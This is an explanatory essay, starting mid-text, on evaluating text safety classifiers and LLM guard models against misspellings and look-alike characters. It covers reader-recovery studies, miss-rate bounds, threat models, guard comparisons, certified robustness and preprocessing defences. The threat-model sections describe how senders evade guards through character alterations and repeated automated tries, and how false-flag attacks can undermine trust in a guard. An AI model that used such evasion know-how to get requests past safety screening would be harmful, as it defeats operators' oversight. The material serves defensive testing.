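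The differences within each class are larger than those between classes. One method that preserves sound lost half the words, even though sound-preserving methods look safest on average.

The top rate, for the internet respellings in the first row, also needs correcting, because a model that Moffett and Dhingra had trained simply to repeat its input got 73.8% of them right. Capitals did not count as errors, so most of these strings probably differed from the original only in letter case. The other two alterations that preserve sound average 62%, about the same as the three based on appearance. The 83% for accented letters and the like is more informative, and it agrees with the finding that accents like those in *ãmîgô* hinder reading only slightly.

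These annotators could probably read somewhat more than 64% of the altered words. They got only 90.2% of the unaltered words right, perhaps because they made typing slips or "corrected" words that were already correct. If they also got a tenth of the altered words they could read wrong for such reasons, their real recovery rate was about 71%. The rate could be higher still for words in a sentence, but Moffett and Dhingra did not test people with context.

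The researchers also tested language models on altered words, both on their own and in context, placing one altered word in the summary of a scientific paper. The scores are now dated. With context, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 recovered about half of the words it had missed without it. A November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 recovered 6 to 9 percentage points more of the words than the human annotators, while the open models of the time mostly did worse than the annotators.

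The last experiment in the paper shows how a benchmark can fail to account for words that readers can't recover. Moffett and Dhingra altered up to half of the words in 2,830 online comments and measured how well models could still classify them. They mixed the alterations so that people would recover about 65.5% of the altered words without context, and treated the results as largely readable. At that rate, a reader who recovers each word independently would recover all four altered words in a comment only 18% of the time. The surrounding sentence would help the reader, but nobody relabelled the comments after they were altered. Moffett and Dhingra acknowledge that some of the models' apparent errors may reflect real changes in meaning.

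### Readable characters and disputed labels

For SinoGlyphBench, Wang and colleagues asked two annotators to identify the originals of 572 altered characters independently, and they were right 99.1% of the time. The researchers had already removed alterations they could not read themselves, which is a sensible way to build a test but also explains much of the high score. The reported rates imply that only about 30 of the 572 were look-alike forms, so the perfect score on those is less reliable than the overall figure.

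Single characters are easier to read than running text in one respect, because someone who sees two parts on their own knows that they belong together. In a sentence, the reader also has to notice that the parts aren't two separate characters, as when reading text without spaces.

The labels are the weaker part of the benchmark. Two people independently sorted all 980 texts into four categories, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.333, compared with 0.93 for HateCheck. The researchers later settled the disagreements under written guidelines, which gave each text a single label but did not make the texts less ambiguous to other readers.

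This ambiguity may explain why accuracy across 12 language models fell by only 5.0 percentage points when the characters changed, even though the models kept only 75.7% of their originally correct answers. Many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. Models that can't read the altered characters would lose correct answers, but they would seldom gain so many new ones unless many of the texts were borderline between two labels.

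### From a 40% miss rate to anywhere between 6% and 63%

Unreadable items make a benchmark's main result hard to interpret. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 altered texts, each of which should be labeled "harmful" if people can read it. A classifier misses 400, a miss rate of 40%. If readers recover the message in only 640 of the texts, the share Ad-Word's annotators achieved with single words, some of the 400 misses may be among the 360 texts that people can't read.

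The miss rate that matters is the one for the 640 readable texts. In the best case for the classifier, it missed all 360 unreadable texts and only 40 readable ones, which gives 40/640, or 6%. In the worst case, all 400 misses were readable texts, which gives 400/640, or 63%. In general,

max(0, *M* − *U*) / *R* ≤ miss rate on readable texts ≤ min(*M*, *R*) / *R*

Here *M* is the number of misses, *U* the number of unreadable texts, and *R* the number of readable ones. The range shrinks quickly as more texts become readable.

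| Readable texts out of 1,000 | Lowest possible miss rate | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 6% | 63% |
| 800 | 25% | 50% |
| 950 | 37% | 42% |
| 990 | 39% | 40% |

The problem can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose a second classifier misses 300 of the same 1,000 texts, all of them readable. Its overall miss rate of 30% makes it look better than the first. But it misses 47% of the readable texts, while the first may miss only 6%.

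The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because alterations that are hard for people are often hard for models too. Moffett and Dhingra found that, within each class, their annotators and models mostly struggled with the same alterations. But GPT-4 could restore scrambled sentences that few people would read easily, so the overlap is far from complete. Establishing the figure requires an item-by-item comparison, and therefore a record of which texts people could read.

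### A test that starts with readers

The following procedure gives a benchmark builder that record. The running example is the program that sorts museum notices into open and closed.

1. Name the readers and the labelling policy, and recruit from that group. For museum notices, this could be adults who read English fluently. A claim about visitors who are still learning English needs its own participants.

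2. Have people label the original texts first, and drop those on which they disagree. This step can remove a lot. In *Digital Guardians* (2025), four people who knew the guidelines relabelled 91 unaltered comments from German newspapers, and all four agreed on only 51. Without this step, a builder could mistake ordinary disagreement for damage caused by the alteration.

3. Fix the threshold before running any classifier. One possible rule is that at least 95% of readers must name the original word, at least 95% must choose the original label, and the typical reading time must not double. The threshold is a lower limit on the probability in the noisy-channel definition, or on the recovery rate that stands in for it. Builders who have already seen the scores may drift towards a threshold that suits them.

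4. Divide the readers into groups, so that nobody sees two versions of the same notice. One group reads the original notices, another reads the altered notices, and a third sees only the altered words. The third group shows how much readers depend on the sentence. People who have just read *not open* will find *nto open* easier than they should.

5. Ask for the label first, then for the word or sentence, and then for how sure the reader is. Asking about a particular word tells readers that something is wrong with it. Record the time to the first answer as well.

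6. Mix in control items. Intact notices show how often readers slip for other reasons, as the unaltered words in Ad-Word did. Notices whose meaning really did change, such as *now open* for *not open*, should get a new label from the readers and from the classifier. If many readers keep the old label for these, they are probably skimming or correcting the text, and their other answers may not mean much.

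7. Publish the recovery rate, the readers' labels, the times and the classifier's answer for every item. Others can then compute the miss rate on readable texts or apply a stricter threshold. Items that fail belong in a separate list, since another group of readers may be able to read them.

The result also needs an interval, because a small sample can easily mislead. If *k* of *n* readers succeed, let *p* = *k*/*n*. A common 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, runs between

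(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. If 16 of 20 readers recover a word, the estimate is 80% and the interval runs from 58% to 92%. The word could be nearly safe or close to a coin toss. With 80 out of 100 readers, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. Even 20 out of 20 leaves a lower limit of 84%, well short of a 95% threshold.

Few benchmark builders can have a hundred readers check every item. They can instead estimate one rate for each kind of alteration, such as inner swaps in words of seven or more letters, by spreading many words over many readers. Words that decide the label should still be checked individually, since an average can hide one swap that changes the meaning, such as *trial* to *trail*, among a hundred harmless ones.

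The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but one person's answers are related, because someone who is good at word puzzles will do well on the whole list. Repeatedly resampling whole readers and whole words from the data, and measuring how much the rate varies, gives a safer interval. Ad-Word's 2,385 answers to altered words come from only five people, so they are much better evidence about the alterations than about readers in general.

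## Threat models for text safety classifiers

Readers can show that an altered text still conveys its message, but not which changes a sender would have reason to make. Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they start from and what their input must still achieve. The table adds examples from text.

| Category | Starting point | What the result must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given text | Look identical to the original | A Cyrillic *а* for a Latin one |
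| Content-preserving perturbation | A given text | Keep the content | *succses* for *success* |
| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | Look genuine to a person | An invented customer review |
| Content-constrained input | Free choice | Deliver certain content | An advertisement in any wording |
| Unconstrained input | Free choice | Only mislead the program | Any string of characters |

Someone who posts abuse is usually content-constrained. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "content troll" who wants to get any objectionable material onto a social media service and doesn't mind if the changes are obvious. Only a sender who needs one exact wording, such as a slogan, has to make content-preserving changes. Spammers are also content-constrained, since any wording that delivers the advertisement will do. So is a person who wants a language model to do something its operator forbids, although the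 content then has to reach a program rather than a human reader.

A sender who is free to choose any wording has no original text, so a limit on the number of edits can't be applied. Tests with altered texts therefore cover only senders who keep to a particular wording. These tests are still worth running because a typing mistake always alters a wording the sender intended. Pinneri and Louizos argue that a guard model must handle ordinary variation in language before it can withstand deliberate attacks.

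### Readers who accept visible changes

An attacker needs to hide a change to a text only if a reader who noticed it would block or ignore the text. Gilmer and colleagues' cases differ in whose side the viewer is on. People who watch a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed. When someone posts a compromising photograph of another person, the viewers are neutral, and the picture only has to show clearly who that person is. A security guard beside a face-recognition camera opposes the intruder, so the intruder's disguise has to pass for a real face.

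Readers of text vary in the same way. Forum members will work to decipher an odd spelling if they expect a joke. A stranger scrolling past doesn't mind the spelling but may not bother to decipher it. Spam recipients will delete a message that looks wrong, so spammers have a reason to avoid visible errors. But the message only has to look genuine, because the recipient never sees an original to compare it with.

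Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable change can help an attacker, because it may be easier to deny or may keep working for longer. But an attacker who can't hide a change can still make a visible one, and testing a classifier only on hidden changes leaves out most of the changes readers would accept.

Hidden changes matter when an innocent person passes the text on. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guard models, describes research in which imperceptible changes to ordinary images made a guard flag them as harmful. The attacker wants the guard to block so much innocent material that users lose trust in it and switch it off. The change must be hidden because anyone who noticed it before uploading the image would use another copy. An attacker could do the same to a paragraph that people copy from a website.

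### What a threat model has to specify

A threat model for a text classifier must specify the intended reader, who may be a person, a language model or both, and the outcome that counts as success. An insult succeeds if its target understands it. An advertisement must also be believed, and a request to a language model succeeds only if the model carries it out.

The next part is the reading cost that the intended reader will bear. Together with the outcome, it defines the set of altered texts that matter:

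*A* = {*x′* : P(*m* | *x′*, *c*) ≥ θ and *K*(*x′*) ≤ *k*}

Here *m* is the message, *x′* the altered text, *c* the context and θ the threshold from the noisy-channel definition, now applied to the whole message. *K*(*x′*) is the extra effort needed to read the altered text, and *k* is the most extra effort this reader will accept, which is high for a willing reader and close to zero for one who is about to delete the message anyway.

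The sender's knowledge and number of tries also matter. If each try has an independent chance *q* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 13%, at least one of ten independent tries succeeds 75% of the time. Real tries aren't independent, and a sender who learns from each one should do better. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who moves second can also learn by collecting the attackers' inputs and training on them, although this stops working once the attackers adapt to the new model.

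A threat model also has to include the harm of wrongly flagging innocent text. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) argue in *RS-Del* that a malware detector can give less protection to harmless files, because attackers have little reason to get a harmless file flagged. That argument is weaker for text, because people often misspell innocent comments without any attacker involved, and an attack meant to undermine trust in a guard depends on false flags.

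### Comment moderation and prompt screening

The entries in this table are typical cases, and a particular service may differ.

| Part | Comment moderation | Screening prompts for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | Other users, sometimes one particular person | The model; the sender reads its reply |
| Required outcome | Readers understand the message | The model carries out the request |
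| Reading cost | Low for strangers, higher for willing readers | No human effort, so the limit is what the model can recover |
| Knowledge and tries | The sender sees whether the comment appears; bans limit further tries | The sender sees each reply, can automate tries and may own a copy of the guard |
| Cost of a false flag | An innocent comment disappears or waits for a moderator | The user doesn't get help with an innocent task |

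Based on estimates from the Durham experiment, people need 4.7 seconds to read a correctly spelled comment of 20 words. If 8 of those words are long enough to alter, swapping two inner letters in each adds about 0.6 seconds, and swapping the first two letters of each adds about 2.6. If a stranger will spend at most one extra second on a comment, only the version with inner swaps belongs in the test.

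That one second is a guess, however. Reading experiments measure how much an alteration slows people who have agreed to read every sentence. They don't measure how soon people give up on a comment that nobody asked them to read. A platform could measure this by recording how long users stay on ordinary misspelled comments.

Human reading data don't set an upper limit on how much a prompt can be perturbed, because a language model can recover text that people can't. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that language models tolerate severe disruption of their tokens and a great deal of added noise. When a safety classifier misses a dangerous request, the miss does harm only if the model can still recover the request.

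The test therefore has to give the same altered requests to the guard and the model, and count a miss only when the model recovers the request. The range for the miss rate on readable texts still applies, with the model in place of the human readers. The operator has to repeat the test when the model changes, even if the guard stays the same.

Human data are still useful for prompts because innocent users make ordinary mistakes. People should also label the original requests, since someone has to decide how the guard should handle them.

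### Guards that react to the alteration

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) document a small guard model for Russian and English in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* and compare it with others. They gave 15 guards a set of Russian requests, each in its normal form and in eight altered forms. These are the results for four of them.

| Guard | Innocent requests flagged, normal | Innocent requests flagged, altered | Harmful requests missed, normal | Harmful requests missed, altered |
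|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 2% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 3% | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 3% | 3% | 10% | 21% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 7% | 24% | 38% | 16% |

Altering the requests raised the miss rate of 12 guards, but three versions of Meta's Llama Guard missed fewer harmful requests after the alteration. Llama Guard 4 also flagged many more innocent requests, so it probably treated odd text as a sign of harm rather than got better at detecting harm. A benchmark of only harmful texts, like HateCheck's spelling tests, would record this as an improvement.

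The figures for HiveTraceGuard-Pro may overstate its performance, because Oblakov and colleagues built the Russian test set themselves and used it to guide development. They also chose every alteration in advance and did not test attacks adapted to their guard, although anyone can download it and test as many attacks as they like.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false-flag rate was highest, at 26%, on text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, a common accident for people who switch between alphabets. A Russian speaker who types *привет* (hello) with the keyboard set to English gets *ghbdtn*, which few people can read at sight. Innocent text can therefore fail a legibility test and still deserve protection from a false flag.

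The rarer harmful text is, the larger the share of flagged requests that are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. At its error rates on unaltered text, HiveTraceGuard-Pro would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 198 others, so about two-thirds of the flagged requests would be harmless. If all 10,000 requests were altered, it would catch 87 and wrongly flag 1,287, raising the harmless share to 94%.

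A guard with a low false-flag rate on ordinary text can still have a high one on difficult text. The guard examined in *0%, 45%, or 99%* blocked 76% to 81% of innocent requests selected to be hard to tell from harmful ones. A moderator who relies on a guard should know its false-flag rate on unaltered text, misspelled text and innocent text about sensitive subjects.

### What edit distance can prove

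The edit distance between two texts can be computed in a fraction of a second, without recruiting readers, and the result is the same no matter who computes it. Edit distance can also serve as a proxy for the sender's effort. In the malware attacks that Huang and colleagues considered, the number of edits grows roughly in line with the number of steps the attacker takes.

The greatest advantage of a threat model that limits the number of edits is that it allows proofs. A certified guarantee establishes that a classifier gives the same label to every text within a certain number of edits of the original, whereas an ordinary test covers only the alterations that somebody thought of. The guarantee holds even if the sender knows everything about the classifier, has unlimited computing power and can try any number of times.

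*RS-Del* obtains such a guarantee by making many copies of an input, deleting most of the elements from each at random, classifying what is left and taking a vote. On malware, where the elements were bytes, the label was correct and provably stable under any 128 edits for 91% of the files. The following year, *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to text, with whole words as the elements.

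Suppose the program deletes each word with probability *p*, and a sender has replaced *r* words. With probability *pʳ*, all the replaced words disappear, and the classifier sees exactly what it could have seen from the original. Each label's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 1 − *pʳ*. The winning label keeps its lead if

*μ*₁ − *μ*₂ ≥ 2(1 − *pʳ*)

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. If the program deletes 90% of the words and the winner has 95% of the vote against 5%, the guarantee covers 5 edits. Even a unanimous vote covers only 6. The same limit applies when the sender adds or removes words. In practice, the program estimates the vote from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, here 95%.

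| Texts | Average length | Words deleted | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with it | Median edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 words | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 words | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 words | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 words | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 words | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

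On spam, the method lost almost no accuracy, and for at least half of the messages its guarantee was the largest possible at that deletion rate. Because the unit is a whole word, the guarantee also covers any misspelling of those six words, however bad. The method requires a lot of computing, since the researchers classified 1,000 shortened copies of each text to choose a label and another 4,000 to estimate the guarantee.

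Film reviews lost the most accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a single word such as "not" can matter in a review. A guarantee for two edits also covers removing that word, so it has the same fault as the guarantee for museum notices.

Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognizable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length, so that roughly the same number of words remains. If it deletes 90% of a 230-word text, it deletes 95% of a 460-word text, leaving 23 words on average in each. Compared with earlier methods, the average number of edits covered rose by more than 50%, and accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. *AdaptDel* describes edit distance as only a "syntactic surrogate" for keeping the meaning.

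### Guarantees for single characters

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) measure changes to a text by the number of character edits, known as Levenshtein or edit distance. They design a classifier so that one edit can change the difference between two labels' scores by at most a known amount *G*. If the right label leads by *g*, it stays ahead for any number of edits below *g*/*G*. Checking this requires no random sampling, and the program processes the text only once.

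Their classifier got 74.8% of news topics right, well below the 93% to 95% in the table above. It was provably right for 38.8% of the texts after any single edit, and for 13.9% after any two. When the researchers tried every possible single edit, 62.1% of the texts kept the correct label, so part of the drop from 74.8% to 38.8% comes from texts the proof missed.

Short texts were harder to certify. News texts with a guarantee for a one-character edit averaged 259 characters, and those without a guarantee averaged 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that such an edit is likely to change the meaning less in a longer text. If so, some of the texts without a guarantee should not have had one, because a one-character edit could change their meaning.

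The researchers also compared ways of training the classifier on single sentences from film reviews. With ordinary training, it classified 86% to 89% of sentences correctly, but the method could guarantee none of those results. The version with the most guaranteed results, 55.7% of sentences, was right only 56.2% of the time. It gave nearly every sentence the same label, so certified accuracy also needs a check with edits that should change the label.

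The method doesn't yet cover transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. One obstacle is that a single edit can change how the tokeniser divides a word. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of similar proofs, describes the method as a first step for language.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, consider it an open problem to define a set of nearby texts that is both meaningful and practical to check. They worked with the classifier's internal representations instead. They collected the representations of 10,000 toxic texts, drew boxes around them and calculated whether the classifier would label every point inside as toxic. For all three classifiers they trained, every arrangement of boxes contained points that the classifier would not label as toxic.

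It is unclear whether those failures matter, because a box also contains points that may not correspond to any text, and the researchers can't turn a failing point back into words. For the largest classifier, a single box captured only 23% of the toxic texts it had not been drawn around. Working with points inside the classifier means having to determine which points correspond to real texts, instead of which texts are close in meaning.

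### Setting the limit by reading cost

The news texts in the *CERT-ED* experiment average 38 words, and the typical guarantee for them covers 2 word edits. Swapping two inner letters in 15 of the 38 words would count as 15 word edits or 30 character edits. Fifteen words is about the share altered in Durham, where inner swaps slowed readers least. A higher deletion rate wouldn't help much, since deleting 95% of the words would leave about two to classify.

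The same guarantee covers replacing *not* with *now*. A limit of two edits therefore excludes some harmless misspellings and allows some changes of meaning. Raising the limit allows more of both.

A limit on how much harder the text becomes to read fits the threat model better, but this difficulty differs between readers, and someone has to measure it because no formula computes it for a new text. Such a limit also lacks general proofs like those for edit distance.

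When there are few possible alterations, a tester can prove that none changes a classifier's label by trying them all. A seven-letter word has four pairs of neighbouring inner letters, so 15 such words allow 60 different single swaps. HiveTraceGuard-Pro takes about 14 milliseconds per request and could check all 60 in less than a second. If the label never changes, the tester has an exact guarantee for these swaps, which are of a kind that readers have been shown to cope with. The tester can also exclude any swap that produces another word, such as *trail*.

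Two swaps in different words give another 1,680 texts, which would take 24 seconds to check. By comparison, a single edit of any kind in the character-level experiment gave up to 85,686 texts. Checking every text becomes impractical when many words change together, because one swap in each of the 15 words allows more than a billion combinations. A tester then has to rely on a sample or find a proof like the ones for edit distance.

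Edit distance is most useful within a limit that readers have set. It can provide a quick first filter or a worst-case guarantee for a few words, as long as the tester separately checks for edits that change the meaning.

### What each defence erases

A defence makes a classifier less sensitive to some difference between texts. If that difference carries meaning in a harmless text, the classifier also becomes less sensitive to that meaning.

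Spelling correction replaces unusual strings with dictionary words before classification. In tests by Moffett and Dhingra, an ordinary spellchecker recovered 50% of the altered words, while people recovered 64%. The spellchecker recovered only 38% of the words altered with look-alike characters. A wrong correction can be worse than none because it gives the classifier a normal-looking text with a different message, such as an invoice for *Marina* instead of *Marian*.

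The system built by Le and colleagues finds candidate corrections by sound and edit distance, then uses a language model to rank them by how well they fit the sentence. This favours the expected word, so it could turn an accurate report of something strange into a report of something ordinary. Correction also removes any meaning the spelling added, such as the possible sarcasm of *greaaat*.

Le and colleagues propose using respellings as a further signal of a writer's intentions. Keeping the original text beside the corrected version would allow this and preserve the meaning that respellings add. But a classifier that learns to associate odd spelling with harm may flag writing by language learners and people with dyslexia, and the Llama Guard results show how large such an effect can be.

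Mapping look-alike characters to a standard form does less damage, and it can keep human writing from being flagged as machine-written. *NormDetect* (2026) tested detectors of machine-written text on 1,000 documents by people. One detector without this step exceeded the 1% limit on false positives after invisible characters were inserted. The NormDetect program, which cleans up the text first, flagged no documents after nine of ten kinds of edit that preserved the wording, and one document after the tenth.

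The mapping still has to suit the language of the text. Removing accents would merge the Spanish *papá* and *papa*, and removing invisible characters would damage Persian text, which uses one to separate parts of a word. An operator can limit the damage by mapping only characters that the language doesn't use, though names and quotations from other languages will remain a problem.

Another option is to train a separate model to recover altered words. Moffett and Dhingra did this with ByT5, a model that reads individual bytes instead of larger tokens. They altered half of the words in a set of comments with look-alike characters, then ran the comments through ByT5 before a language model classified them. The alterations had lowered the classifier's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, from 0.80 to 0.65. The recovery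 step raised it to 0.77.

ByT5's success depended on training with the same kinds of alteration. It recovered 79% of look-alike words after training on such words, but only 22% after training on respellings and typing errors. Larger versions did little better in most tests. Reading individual characters keeps information that a tokeniser may obscure, but a model must still learn which differences to ignore. Moffett and Dhingra warn that better recovery could help a censor find activists who disguise their words for legitimate reasons.

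Training the classifier itself on altered text avoids a separate correction step. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2018 study in which this reduced the damage done by noisy text. If only harmful texts are altered, however, the classifier can learn to treat alteration as a sign of harm. Oblakov and colleagues therefore altered both harmful and innocent training texts. Their classifier had one of the lowest miss rates on altered requests, but its false positive rate still rose from 2% to 13%.

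Training a classifier to ignore small edits can make it treat *trial* and *trail* as the same word, so the training set needs small edits that change the correct label as well as edits that don't. Operators should test a spellchecker or character map on both kinds of edit before using it to preprocess a classifier's input.
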